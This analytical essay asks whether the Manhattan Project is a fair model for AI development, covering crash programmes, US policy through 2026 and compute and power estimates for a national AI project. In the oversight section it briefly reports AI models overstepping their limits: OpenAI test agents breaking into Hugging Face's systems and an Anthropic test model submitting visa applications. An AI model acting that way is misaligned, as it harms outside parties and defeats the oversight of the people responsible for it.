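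Mowery and colleagues add that the price of fossil fuels leaves out the damage they do, so buyers have too little reason to switch. They therefore want a carbon tax or a limit on emissions as well as research. Such measures hurt some established industries, which creates a political difficulty that Groves never faced on the same scale. Public funding has also been unsteady. The US Department of Energy's research spending fell from over $10 billion around 1980 to under $4 billion in the late 1990s, in constant prices. Stine notes that people generally consider the energy programmes of the 1970s less successful than the Manhattan Project or Apollo.

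Mowery and colleagues prefer the example of American computing after 1945. Several government agencies paid for different approaches, and the armed forces bought early chips and computers at high prices. Military buyers often required a supplier to share its methods with a second manufacturer, which spread knowledge and limited monopoly. Publicly funded farm research also did well, because state governments controlled much of it and local advisers showed farmers how to use the results. But established producers pushed this research towards their immediate needs, and it was slow to take up biotechnology. Mowery and colleagues therefore still want a central body to set broad priorities and judge results.

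Solar power has since developed much as they would have expected. German subsidies created a market, Chinese manufacturers expanded to supply it, and the price of panels fell by about 90 per cent during the 2010s. The Fifth Generation machines, by contrast, worked but found few buyers. Operation Warp Speed is a partial exception to the argument. Millions of people had to accept the vaccine, but a single customer, the government, bought it for them.

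Wellerstein's article for the Federation of American Scientists reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. He objects to the Manhattan Project as a model because its secrecy kept Congress from supervising it and hid its rising cost. Secrecy also hid a change of purpose, from deterring a German bomb to using American ones on Japan, and limited discussion of the long-term consequences. Yet it did not keep out Soviet spies. Wellerstein would accept another such project only against a threat as grave as a Nazi bomb had seemed.

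This argument is mainly about whether a country should want such a project, while Mowery and colleagues ask whether it would work. The argument is also weaker against crash programmes in general, because Apollo and the Human Genome Project did most of their work in public and still met their targets. A government can therefore copy the Manhattan Project's money and urgency without its secrecy.

### Successes and failures

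Of the six completed or long-running programmes, three met their main targets and three did not. The clearest difference is how much people knew at the start. The planners of Apollo, the genome project and Operation Warp Speed could list most of the remaining tasks, while the other three programmes still needed basic discoveries that nobody knew how to schedule. Mowery and colleagues quote a study of vaccine research that draws the same distinction. The study supports a centrally directed mission only when the way forward is fairly clear and the work is inherently large, and warns that central decisions can otherwise suppress new ideas.

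It also helped when everyone could tell whether the goal had been met, as with bringing astronauts back from the Moon or getting a vaccine through its trial. "Cancer", however, covers many diseases, and people could disagree about whether a computer really reasoned.

The other columns of the table separate the two groups less well. Strategic Computing had a single customer and still missed its targets. The genome project spent far less than Apollo, yet both succeeded. Apollo settled on one route early, while Operation Warp Speed paid for six vaccines. The search for a cancer cure also followed several routes, but none of them led to a cure in time.

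Even the clearest pattern rests on very little evidence. There are 20 ways to pick three programmes out of six, so an irrelevant feature shared by three of them would have a 1 in 20 chance of matching the three successes exactly. Somebody who checked five independent features of this kind would have about a 23 per cent chance of finding at least one perfect match by luck. The six are also well-known cases, not a random sample, and some had more ambitious targets than others, since reading a genome is a more modest goal than curing cancer.

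The pattern also looks neater in hindsight. Many specialists in 2020 thought even eighteen months was optimistic for a vaccine, though the science turned out to be ready. The Japanese planners believed in 1982 that they had a sound technical basis for their computers, but machine intelligence was not ready. Knowing enough at the start may be the most important condition for a crash programme, but it is also the one planners are most likely to misjudge.

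## How has the comparison been applied to AI?

People use the Manhattan Project to make four claims about AI. Some predict that the most advanced AI development will end up in one project, probably under a government. Some claim that a crash programme would produce AGI sooner, and others recommend that a government start one. Critics cite the Manhattan Project as a warning that people who rush to build a powerful technology may lose control over how others use it. These claims are separate, so a person could expect a single government project and dread it, or think that a crash programme would work and still oppose it.

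### From a start-up proposal to a federal commission

The comparison was common well before any government proposed to build AGI. In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, Martin and Halina (2019) note that people often applied it to DeepMind, the London company that set out to build AGI and is now part of Google. They also quote Ron Brachman, a former DARPA research director, who thought a Manhattan Project was probably necessary to build a machine as competent as a three-year-old child.

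In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk to ask whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". He thought that people would almost certainly develop AI anyway, and that it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. He hoped to recruit many of the top fifty or so researchers, offer them start-up pay and have a non-profit hold the technology for the world's benefit. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation. That December, they and several others announced OpenAI.

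Altman's proposal borrowed only the Manhattan Project's idea of gathering the best people to work on one goal. No government would direct the work, and its purpose was to create a rival to Google, which made AI development more distributed.

In his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used the comparison to predict that the United States government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected this because he thought no start-up could handle superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all intellectual tasks. He thought AI companies might join the project through contracts, much as aircraft manufacturers work with the Pentagon, so the government would not have to nationalise them. He also recommended that the government start such a project. By December 2026 it had not done so,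 but the dates he gave had not yet passed.

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to advise it on China, formally recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Gibbons, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, 2026). It asked Congress to allow multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud-computing and data-centre companies. It also wanted AI supplies to have a DX rating, the Pentagon's highest priority for orders from industry and the modern counterpart of Groves's AAA rating. Because the money could have gone to several competing companies, the program might have looked more like Operation Warp Speed than the Manhattan Project.

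Congress did not create the programme, but in a defence act of December 2025 it took the much smaller step of telling the Pentagon to set up a committee to study the most advanced future AI, including AGI. The federal actions that people have since compared with the Manhattan Project came from the President and his departments.

### The Genesis Mission

In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" on a visit to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which grew out of the wartime uranium site. His department has also posted on X that "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN", according to Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, but neither statement changed how anyone developed AI.

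On 24 November 2025 President Donald Trump called for "a historic national effort, comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" in the executive order that launched the Genesis Mission (Federal Register, 2025). The Department of Energy was to combine the government's scientific data and supercomputers in one platform. Researchers would use it to train AI models, test hypotheses and automate parts of their work, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). The energy secretary had 90 days to list the available computers, including those of industry partners, and 120 days to choose the first data and models (Ballotpedia, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, 2025).

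Some of this resembles the wartime project. One department leads, the federal government pays, and the platform must meet rules on classified information and suppliers. But the department's goal, according to *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), is to double the productivity and impact of American science within ten years. That means using AI in research, from reactor design to new materials. Companies such as OpenAI can contribute, but they still decide which frontier models to train.

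The department announced its first 278 projects in July 2026, after receiving more than 5,000 applications. Huxiu's *美国启动创世纪计划* (2026), a Chinese account, lists 168 led by universities, 87 by national laboratories, 19 by companies and four by non-profits. According to the article, the aim is not to train a bigger chatbot. The department plans to drop weak projects after short trials, as a venture-capital fund might, which worries some scientists who want support for long-term basic research. Groves also paid for several approaches at once, but all of them were meant to produce a bomb, while the Genesis projects have hundreds of different goals.

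The funding is also much smaller than the Manhattan Project's as a share of the economy. Scientific American noted at the launch that the order set no budget and came amid large cuts to federal research grants. By July 2026 the White House put federal commitments at more than $5 billion. Even if the government spent $5 billion in a single year, that would be less than 0.02 per cent of an economy of roughly $30 trillion, compared with 0.42 per cent for the Manhattan Project in 1944.

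Supporters and critics both notice that the politics differ from those of 1942. Malmgren (2026), in *AI is Trump's Manhattan Project*, welcomes a chance for Trump and his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to take control of science from an entrenched bureaucracy. During the war, however, leaders of the scientific establishment such as Bush and Conant persuaded Roosevelt to act. In an October 2026 column for the *Financial Times*, the historian Adam Tooze describes the Manhattan Project as the ideal example of industrial policy run by government experts. He writes that it began the age of publicly funded university science, which the Trump administration opposes.

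People also still disagree about what Genesis should achieve. In Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), a columnist urges Trump to direct it at curing cancer before his term ends in January 2029. He calls this "very doable", especially now that AI developers have committed $2.4 billion of computing. Some of Nixon's supporters had allowed five years for the same goal. The proposed deadline is much nearer than Genesis's present ten-year goal, but setting it would not make the biology of cancer simpler.

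### Oversight of the companies

In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* of June 2026, Trump ordered officials to work with industry to find and repair software vulnerabilities. He also asked frontier developers to submit advanced models to the government up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, according to FEDagent's *President Trump Orders National Security Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption*.

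Days later, President Trump issued instructions to military and intelligence agencies in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also calls for new rules on autonomous weapons. MyChesCo's *Trump Orders Faster AI Deployment Across U.S. Military, Intelligence Agencies* explains that the agencies must make models from several suppliers available so that they depend less on any one supplier. This helps keep several developers in business, whereas a government preparing a single project would have more reason to favour one.

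In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. More than 1,300 employees of frontier developers later signed an open letter asking the industry to "pace the frontier", according to Townhall. In September, Trump and the heads of several leading AI companies signed a White House accord in which the companies promised to accept outside evaluators.

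On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general and has said he is banning the older term, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), so the name does not imply a project to build superintelligence. His announcement, quoted in Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, gave the force the job of "coordinating the effort of the Federal Government". It will not operate as a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* The Manhattan Project did not seek advice from the public, but the force will consult consumers, religious organisations and public interest groups, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

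The White House's Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that the force's members asked the President's science advisers to study risks to computer security and infrastructure, biological risks, and the control of AI models. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that they discussed no new laws or rules. Emil Michael, a senior defence official, will build a system for companies to report breaches and other incidents. The force's first case concerned a test model at the AI developer Anthropic that had submitted visa applications.

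The Italian newspaper Il Giornale likened the force to Roosevelt's decision to hand the bomb to the military in 1942, because Trump had placed AI within the national security apparatus and left Congress out. The comparison is fair about who supervises the work, but not about who directs it. Groves gave orders to the people building the bomb. Clayton coordinates agencies and receives reports, while the companies decide what to build and find the money for it.

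On 3 December members of the force met six companies to set dates for carrying out the accord. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls a month later, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

| Step | Does it centralise frontier development? |
|---|---|
| Review commission's proposal, November 2024 | It would have centralised funding, but Congress did not adopt it |
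| Wright's "Manhattan Project 2", February 2025 | No: it was only a description |
| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | No: it funds and coordinates the use of AI in science |
| Order and memorandum, June 2026 | No: they provide for early access to models and purchases from several developers |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No: companies accept outside oversight |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | No: it coordinates agencies and oversees developers |
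| Justice Department task force, November 2026 | No: it pursues criminals and foreign agents who misuse AI |

Federal oversight became more concentrated during 2026, although development did not. Incident reports and early access to models would be useful both to a government that later decided to take over AI development and to one that meant to supervise private companies indefinitely, so the change in oversight is only weak evidence for the prediction of a single project.

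### Which differences have lasted?

Some objections to the comparison now hold up better than others. In 2019 Martin and Halina wrote that no single AI project had funding close to the Manhattan Project's, which they put at $30 billion in modern money. The largest technology companies now spend more than that on AI each year. Martin and Halina also thought that concern about AI could not match the fear of a Nazi bomb. The American government now says on its official site, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, that the country is in a race it intends to win, but this slogan doesn't prove that officials are as frightened as the wartime physicists were.

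Martin and Halina's argument about science is harder to judge. They pointed out that the Manhattan Project could draw on decades of nuclear physics, while nobody understood the principles of intelligence. Researchers still lack a general theory of intelligence, but they have built far more capable systems without one. Martin and Halina also understate how much physics the wartime scientists still had to learn. The original plans did not account for spontaneous fission in reactor-made plutonium or the build-up of xenon in the Hanford reactor. Their point about people has held up best. The war brought most of the leading experts into one project, whereas AI researchers work for competing companies.

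### Who started the work

A commentator in Mint thinks the most important fact about the bomb is that the government initiated and oversaw the whole project, which in his view makes AI its polar opposite. This overstates the contrast, since universities did most of the early uranium work, often with private money. He also believes the government understood the exact nature of the science, but in 1942 Groves's scientists were still unsure how much material a bomb needed.

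AI development differs more sharply from the Manhattan Project in who controls the work and who stands to profit. The government set the Manhattan Project's goal and bore the financial risk. Tooze writes that the main figures in AI are business people with enormous conflicts of interest. Their companies first paid for research with their own cash and have come to depend on Wall Street. He adds that when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned of catastrophe and asked for a slower pace, people immediately suspected them of seeking regulations to protect their market position.

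This difference most weakens the prediction that there will be a single project. Roosevelt could centralise atomic research fairly easily because it consisted mainly of university groups with small budgets. A president who wanted one AI project would have to merge or take over companies that have shareholders, lenders and customers. That would be harder but not impossible, since governments have controlled private industry in wartime. Companies could also merge on their own. The difference weakens the claim about speed less, because a government could pay existing companies to work faster, as governments have done with vaccines.

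### Many uses and many buyers

The wartime bomb had one use and one customer, whereas developers sell the same AI model to programmers, banks, scientists and armies. Martin and Halina therefore compare AI with the electrical grid. Private companies built the first parts of the grid piecemeal, people argued about who should control it, and it needed regulation before it could work on a large scale.

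The market for AI mainly weakens the claim about speed. The Manhattan Project replaced small research grants with a serious attempt to build a bomb, whereas AI developers already have investors and customers who reward them for moving quickly. A crash programme would add to an existing effort, so the Manhattan Project is a poor guide to how much difference it would make. Sales also make a single project less likely because they let several developers continue without government support.

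But the electricity grid gives the prediction some support, because it shows that a technology can start with many private owners and still end up under one authority. In most American cities, one regulated company came to supply the electricity, since a second set of wires would have been wasteful. Britain nationalised its electricity industry in 1948.

### No single finishing point

After the Trinity test, everyone on the Manhattan Project knew that it had succeeded. Martin and Halina point out that researchers do not agree on how they would recognise AGI. Narrower targets, such as beating the best human chess player, are easy to check, but pursuing them would mean many separate projects instead of one. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* makes a related point about strategy. A country either has nuclear weapons or does not, and even a crude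 weapon transforms its position, whereas the strategic value of AI rises continuously as the systems improve.

Nuclear development continued after the Trinity test. Tooze notes that dangers of the kind Silicon Valley now discusses appeared only with the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s. Still, the wartime project had a definite target, unlike AI development.

The lack of a finishing point weakens both the claim about speed and the recommendation. Managers cannot schedule backwards from a goal they cannot define, and Congress could not tell whether such a programme had succeeded or when to stop funding it. The lack of a finishing point also makes a single project less likely, because being second is still valuable when every improvement counts, so rivals have reason to continue.

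A government could avoid part of this problem by choosing a more specific goal, which would make a crash programme easier to manage but no wiser. One such goal is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human help. Researchers could test for it by leaving people out of the process. The Townhall columnist thinks companies are already racing towards this and wants them to stop, because he considers it the main danger.

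### Copying the result

Even with a stolen American design, Soviet engineers had to build reactors and chemical plants before they could make a bomb. A trained AI model, by contrast, is a set of numbers stored in computer files, and anyone who obtains those files can run the model with far less computing power than its developer needed to train it. Some developers publish the files as open-weight models, which anyone can download. Gibbons quotes two experts who find nothing in the nuclear world comparable to the public release of such a capability. AI Frontiers observes that even companies that keep the files private want as many people as possible to use their products.

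Easy copying mainly weakens the recommendation. The review commission wanted the United States to win a race, but a lead is worth less if a rival can steal or download the result. Easy copying also weakens the prediction, because another group can start from a copied model without paying to train its own. It does not affect the claim about speed, since a programme could reach its goal quickly and soon lose its lead. A developer can protect its best model by selling only access and keeping the files on its own computers, which it must then guard.

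### The warning

The warning still applies despite most of these differences because it concerns power and haste more than technology. Martin and Halina see one strong likeness between AI and the Manhattan Project, which is that making something work is only part of success. In the Franck Report of June 1945, a group of Chicago scientists argued against a surprise attack on Japan with the bomb and predicted an arms race, but the government used the bomb anyway. *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines*, published in Common Dreams, draws the more hopeful lesson that scientists have considerable influence and must take responsibility for using it. The employees' letter of 2026 gives this view some support because the White House accord followed it, although the hacking incident had also put pressure on everyone involved.

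Gibbons compares the heads of companies developing frontier AI with the American president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. Like the president, they are individuals whose decisions could harm millions of people, though the harm would come later, through others who misuse the models.

Another version of the warning is that a country may be racing against nobody. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) makes this point about the mistaken American fear of a German bomb. Another opponent of a second Manhattan Project, writing in Common Dreams, asks governments to give up the idea that outpacing their rivals makes them safe.

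The market for AI weakens this version of the comparison, because it makes rivals' progress easier to judge. American scientists had to guess at German progress, whereas anyone can test the models that Chinese companies release. Outsiders still cannot test models that a company or government keeps to itself, so if the most advanced work is secret, a race could still be based on a wrong guess about a rival's progress.

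## Could a national crash programme speed up AI?

More money speeds up a project only if its managers know what to buy. Levin and Maas, who asked in 2020 whether a crash programme could produce AGI, illustrate this with an imaginary American bomb project that starts in 1932. Even with 40 per cent of gross domestic product, compared with the Manhattan Project's peak of 0.4 per cent, it would probably not have produced a bomb by 1935. James Chadwick discovered the neutron only in 1932. Physicists did not identify uranium-235 until 1935 or fission until the end of 1938, so nobody in 1932 could have known that a separation plant was worth building.

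### Surface area and the runway

Levin and Maas use the term "surface area" for how far people can split a problem into parts and work on them all at once. If each discovery depends on the one before, the surface area is small and extra researchers have to wait.

Suppose a goal is ten years away, and four of those years are taken up by steps that must be done one after another. Unlimited staff and equipment might shrink the other six years to almost nothing, but the project would still take four years. If eight of the ten years were sequential, the same budget would save only two years. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who used a similar argument in 1967 to show the limits of running many processors at once.

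The "runway" is the period in which researchers understand a goal well enough for a crash programme to reach it in a few years. As a rough measure, Levin and Maas suggest that such a programme would cut a path of more than a decade to about three and a half years, as with the bomb, or eight at most, as with Apollo. A government with enough money and urgency could do this without a guarded campus, by quietly paying private companies and spreading the work across the country. In 2020 they estimated that the Manhattan Project's share of American output would equal about $80 billion a year, and they thought only a few governments could afford such a programme.

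They described three possibilities. They thought it most likely that a runway would come, but only after more basic research. The second possibility was that the field had already reached it, so larger versions of existing models would be enough and a government could overtake OpenAI simply by outspending it. The third was that there would never be a runway. In that case, a single unpredictable discovery would suddenly turn existing computers and software into AGI, and a huge budget would not have helped much at any stage before it.

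Their judgement that AI was not yet on the runway rested mostly on the behaviour of well-informed people. Hardly any leading researchers claimed to have a full plan for AGI. No AI laboratory received even a few billion dollars a year, although five technology companies each spent more than $10 billion on research and development and could have funded a laboratory on that scale. There were also no persistent rumours of a secret government programme. The inference was reasonable in 2020, but the evidence about funding has since reversed.

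### Six signs, six years later

Levin and Maas proposed six signs that a field has reached the runway: a list of defined sub-problems, a known relation between resources and results, progress that depends more on capital than on rare talent, several approaches that can proceed in parallel, fast feedback from experiments, and changes in how companies and governments behave.

By the end of 1942, the atomic bomb's designers could name most of the problems they had to solve, such as enriching uranium and bringing a critical mass together quickly enough. For AI, the 2025 report *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned from the research institute Epoch AI, calls it unclear how much more computing AGI would take and whether it would also need new algorithms. Models have improved considerably since then, but developers still have not agreed on a list of the problems left to solve.

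Researchers understand much better than they did in 2020 how resources affect results. The training compute of leading models has grown four to five times a year since 2010. *AI in 2030* finds that once models begin to improve at a task as they get larger, they tend to keep improving predictably. A planner can use this to forecast test scores, but not AGI, because nobody knows which scores would amount to it. The relation between resources and results also keeps changing, so a three-year budget based on today's costs could soon be badly wrong. A study summarised in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* found that the cost of a given level of AI performance had fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023.

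Progress in AI now depends heavily on capital, and companies are spending more. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Levin and Maas reasoned that a laboratory which suddenly seeks far more money has probably found a productive use for it. They had research funding in mind, but developers now also need chips to serve customers. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Spending on this scale is therefore good evidence of demand for AI, but weaker evidence that AGI is near.

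The American government has not acted as if it saw a clear path for a crash programme. It has sped up permits for data centres, according to *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, and its Super Intelligence Force is studying AI risks and the possible effects of too much regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, but neither effort is a programme to build anything.

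The evidence on parallel work and feedback is mixed. Several companies try different methods at the same time, and researchers can test many changes on small models within days, but a full-sized training run takes months. AI agents that write code and run experiments might do the work of far more researchers than any government could hire. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes an October 2026 finding that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, at public prices, had recently been doubling about every month. That measures how much work they give to the agents, not how much faster research has become. Doubling every month would multiply the value by about 4,000 in a year, so it cannot continue for long.

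AI in late 2026 is therefore on a runway to larger models, since companies know what to buy and roughly what they will get for it. The six signs cannot show whether larger models will lead to AGI. It seems more plausible now than it did in 2020 that the field was already on the runway then, because developers have made so much progress by enlarging the same general kind of system. But they have also changed their training methods, so 2020 may still have been too early.

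### Epoch AI's estimate

It is possible to estimate how large a model a national project could train without a theory of AGI. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated that an American project could complete a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027. That is about 500 times the 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train Grok 3, the largest model then known. They assumed that the government would start the project, pool private computing resources and spend as large a share of national output as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did. They did not predict or recommend such a project.

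The calculation multiplies the money by what it buys and by how long the chips run:

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | The share of the money that goes on hardware |
| 1 + 1.3 + 1.3² | Three years of purchases, with 30 per cent more computing for each dollar every year |
| $244 billion | Spending per year |
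| 2.2 × 10¹⁰ | Operations per second for each dollar spent on Nvidia's H100 chip |
| 8.64 million | The number of seconds in 100 days, the length of the run |
| 0.4 | Utilisation: the share of the chips' theoretical speed that training achieves |
| 2 | The gain from using 8-bit numbers, which chips process twice as fast as 16-bit ones |

$244 billion is 0.8 per cent of American output, the same share that the whole of NASA received at the height of Apollo. The Manhattan Project's share, 0.4 per cent, would be $122 billion. Because compute is proportional to the budget, a programme of that size would reach only about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 150 times the compute used for Grok 3.

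Berg and Ho also made an estimate from the supply of chips. They projected that Nvidia's sales to American companies would reach the equivalent of 27 million H100s by the end of 2027, and estimated that a training run on those chips would use around 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. With the utilisation and number format from the first calculation, the estimate falls to about 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP, close to their headline figure.

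### The electricity

Berg and Ho concluded that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts (GW), compared with New York City's average consumption of 5.7 GW. Their footnote lists a utilisation rate of 0.4 among the assumptions, which seems to be a mistake. Utilisation is the amount of useful arithmetic a chip does as a share of its theoretical maximum. A chip still draws much of its full power while it waits for data, so a project could not supply it with only 40 per cent of that power.

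Their other assumptions make it possible to check this. A server with eight H100s draws 10,200 watts, or 1,275 watts per chip. Adding 10 per cent for cooling and other overheads gives 1.4 kilowatts per chip, so 27 million H100s would need about 38 GW. Newer chips do the same work with about half the power, so the total falls to roughly 18.5 GW. Multiplying this by 0.4 gives 7.4 GW, which matches the published figure.

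Later estimates support the higher number. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the power needed for the world's 15 million H100-equivalents at more than 10 GW. At that rate, the project's 27 million would need more than 18 GW. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 1.9 GW of data-centre capacity and, by Epoch AI's estimate, 1.7 million H100-equivalents. At OpenAI's rate the project would need 30 GW, although chips bought later would use less power.

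The correction matters because Berg and Ho thought that electricity would not hold the project back for some time. They compared their 7.4 GW with the 8.8 GW of new gas-fired capacity planned for 2027, but that capacity would cover less than half of 18.5 GW. They also considered expanding sites in Texas and Pennsylvania with power from nearby plants, which they estimated would take about 2 per cent of Texas's generating capacity or 6 per cent of Pennsylvania's. With 18.5 GW, the shares rise to about 10 and 29 per cent. A government could still find that much electricity by spreading the chips over several states, but engineers would then have to run one training job across distant sites.

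### New money and pooled chips

Much of the 500-fold increase would happen without a national project. If the largest training run keeps growing four- to fivefold a year, it will be 50 to 100 times larger by the end of 2027 than when Grok 3 was released in February 2025. The project would produce a run five to ten times as large as this trend would. That difference equals 12 to 20 months of growth at the existing rate, somewhat less than the two years Berg and Ho claim.

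Pooling accounts for most of this gain. Berg and Ho estimate that bringing the country's AI chips under one organisation would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power, equivalent to about a year's growth, even if nobody built anything extra. Everything else, including new money, accounts for the remaining factor of between 1 and 2.5. They also note that $244 billion a year was in line with what American companies were already on course to spend on Nvidia's hardware.

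A merger of AI companies could have brought much of the same gain without a crash programme. But in the Manhattan Project, Groves had no private uranium plants to combine, so he had to pay for new ones.

### Private spending has overtaken the comparison

American companies now spend far more than Berg and Ho assumed. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), as of late October Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned $720–740 billion of capital spending (buildings and equipment) for 2026. This is about six times the $122 billion that would match the Manhattan Project's share of output, and Amazon's $220 billion alone exceeds that amount.

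These sums do not measure AI spending in the United States, because they include data centres abroad, ordinary cloud computing and Amazon's warehouses, and leave out other large spenders such as Oracle and SpaceX. *The Growth Impulse from the Data Center Boom* (Klein, 2026) finds that the same four companies and Oracle spent about $150 billion in the first quarter of 2026, equivalent to about 2 per cent of that quarter's American output.

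*The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026) gives a narrower estimate for the same quarter, less than half as large. It puts US spending on AI data centres, computers and networking at about 0.8 per cent of output. Government statistics have no category for AI, as *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (Axios, 2026) points out, so economists have to infer the amount. Epoch AI counts data-centre construction, networking equipment and company spending on computers above the 2015 to 2022 trend. Some of that extra spending may be unrelated to AI. Much of the equipment is also imported, so the figure is a better measure of American spending on AI than of American production of it.

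Broader forecasts are higher. *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says* (Roeloffs, 2026) reports that the research firm TS Lombard estimates US investment in AI and data centres at about 2 per cent of GDP for the whole of 2026. Epoch AI expected worldwide AI capital spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion.

| Spending | Share of US output | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
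| Manhattan Project, 1944 | 0.42% | One programme, including wages and running costs |
| OpenAI's computing, 2026 | 0.16% | One developer, including service to customers |
| AI infrastructure in the US, first quarter of 2026 | 0.8% | Data centres, computers and networking |
| AI and data centres in the US, 2026 forecast | 2% | A broader definition of the same investment |
| Four companies' capital spending, 2026 plans | 2.4% | All their projects worldwide |
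| Worldwide AI capital spending, 2026 forecast | 3% | Every country, measured against US output alone |

Even the narrow estimate is nearly twice the Manhattan Project's share. But the Manhattan Project spent its money on one goal, whereas this money goes to competing companies that also use their chips to recommend videos, rank advertisements and answer customers' questions. OpenAI's $50 billion is more comparable to a single project's budget, and its share is well under half of the Manhattan Project's.

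Levin and Maas defined a crash programme as one with ten to a hundred times the resources of existing projects. In 2020 a government could easily have afforded the lower end of that range. Ten times OpenAI's computing budget would now be $500 billion a year. That is 1.6 per cent of American output, about four times the share spent on the Manhattan Project.

### What could a government still add?

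The chips in Berg and Ho's projection may already exist by the end of 2026. About 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI expected computing capacity to roughly triple again in 2026. Even if only half of that capacity is in the United States, it would equal about as many chips as Berg and Ho projected for a year later. The largest training run Epoch AI has estimated is still only about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for Grok 4, though developers now disclose so little that there may have been larger ones.

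One reason for the gap is that nobody uses all of these chips for a single run. According to *AI in 2030*, a frontier training run occupied only about 2.5 per cent of the installed capacity of leading AI chips. At the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory together probably had fewer than 8 million H100-equivalents of working AI chips, out of about 16 million worldwide. OpenAI alone had 1.7 million, so merging the five would have given its researchers at most about five times as much computing, which is close to Berg and Ho's figure for pooling.

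However, the chips are already in use. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, is growing about tenfold a year, while supply is growing three- to fourfold. A government that wanted chips for its own training run would have to take them from customers who already have too few. This would also cut the revenue that pays for the next data centres.

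More public money would not quickly produce more chips. The Federal Reserve (2026) describes high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI processors, as an increasingly binding constraint. Two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make most of it. An extra $100 billion in federal spending might mainly raise the price, since companies are already bidding for everything the factories can supply. Berg and Ho acknowledge they did not account for such price effects.

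Priority orders have a similar limit. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can require American firms to fill its orders first, as Groves's officers could with an AAA rating. It could move a national project to the front of Nvidia's queue, but this would only redirect chips from other American buyers. The law does not bind the factories in Taiwan and South Korea that make the chips and memory. Most of Groves's suppliers were in the United States, and the government could also ration what their other customers received.

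A government could help most with electricity. Power plants of more than 3 GW have usually taken about five years to build, according to an earlier Epoch AI study that Berg and Ho cite, whereas xAI built its first large data centre, Colossus, in just over four months. Officials can speed up permits, give a project priority for turbines and transformers, and take electricity from existing plants. No company has these powers, but using them would leave other customers with less electricity or higher bills.

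A government could also keep the work going if investors lost confidence. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent about $45 billion more cash than they brought in during the third quarter of 2026, compared with a $36 billion surplus a year earlier. Bank of America expects the largest data-centre companies to spend up to $1.16 trillion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their operations bring in, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. If lenders refused to cover the difference, public money could prevent a slowdown. This may be a better argument for a national programme than the hope of a large speedup, because the size of the effect would not depend on finding spare chips.

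### Steps that money cannot shorten

Developers scale up in stages rather than going directly from one model to another 500 times as large. They run experiments at several sizes to find out which methods still work, and then trial runs to catch faults. Berg and Ho suggest that this work may be one reason OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and far more effort to train than the company expected. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reports that companies use most of their research computing for experiments, generating data and training models they never release. A project that put all its chips into one enormous run would have none left for the experiments and trial runs researchers need to learn how to carry it out.

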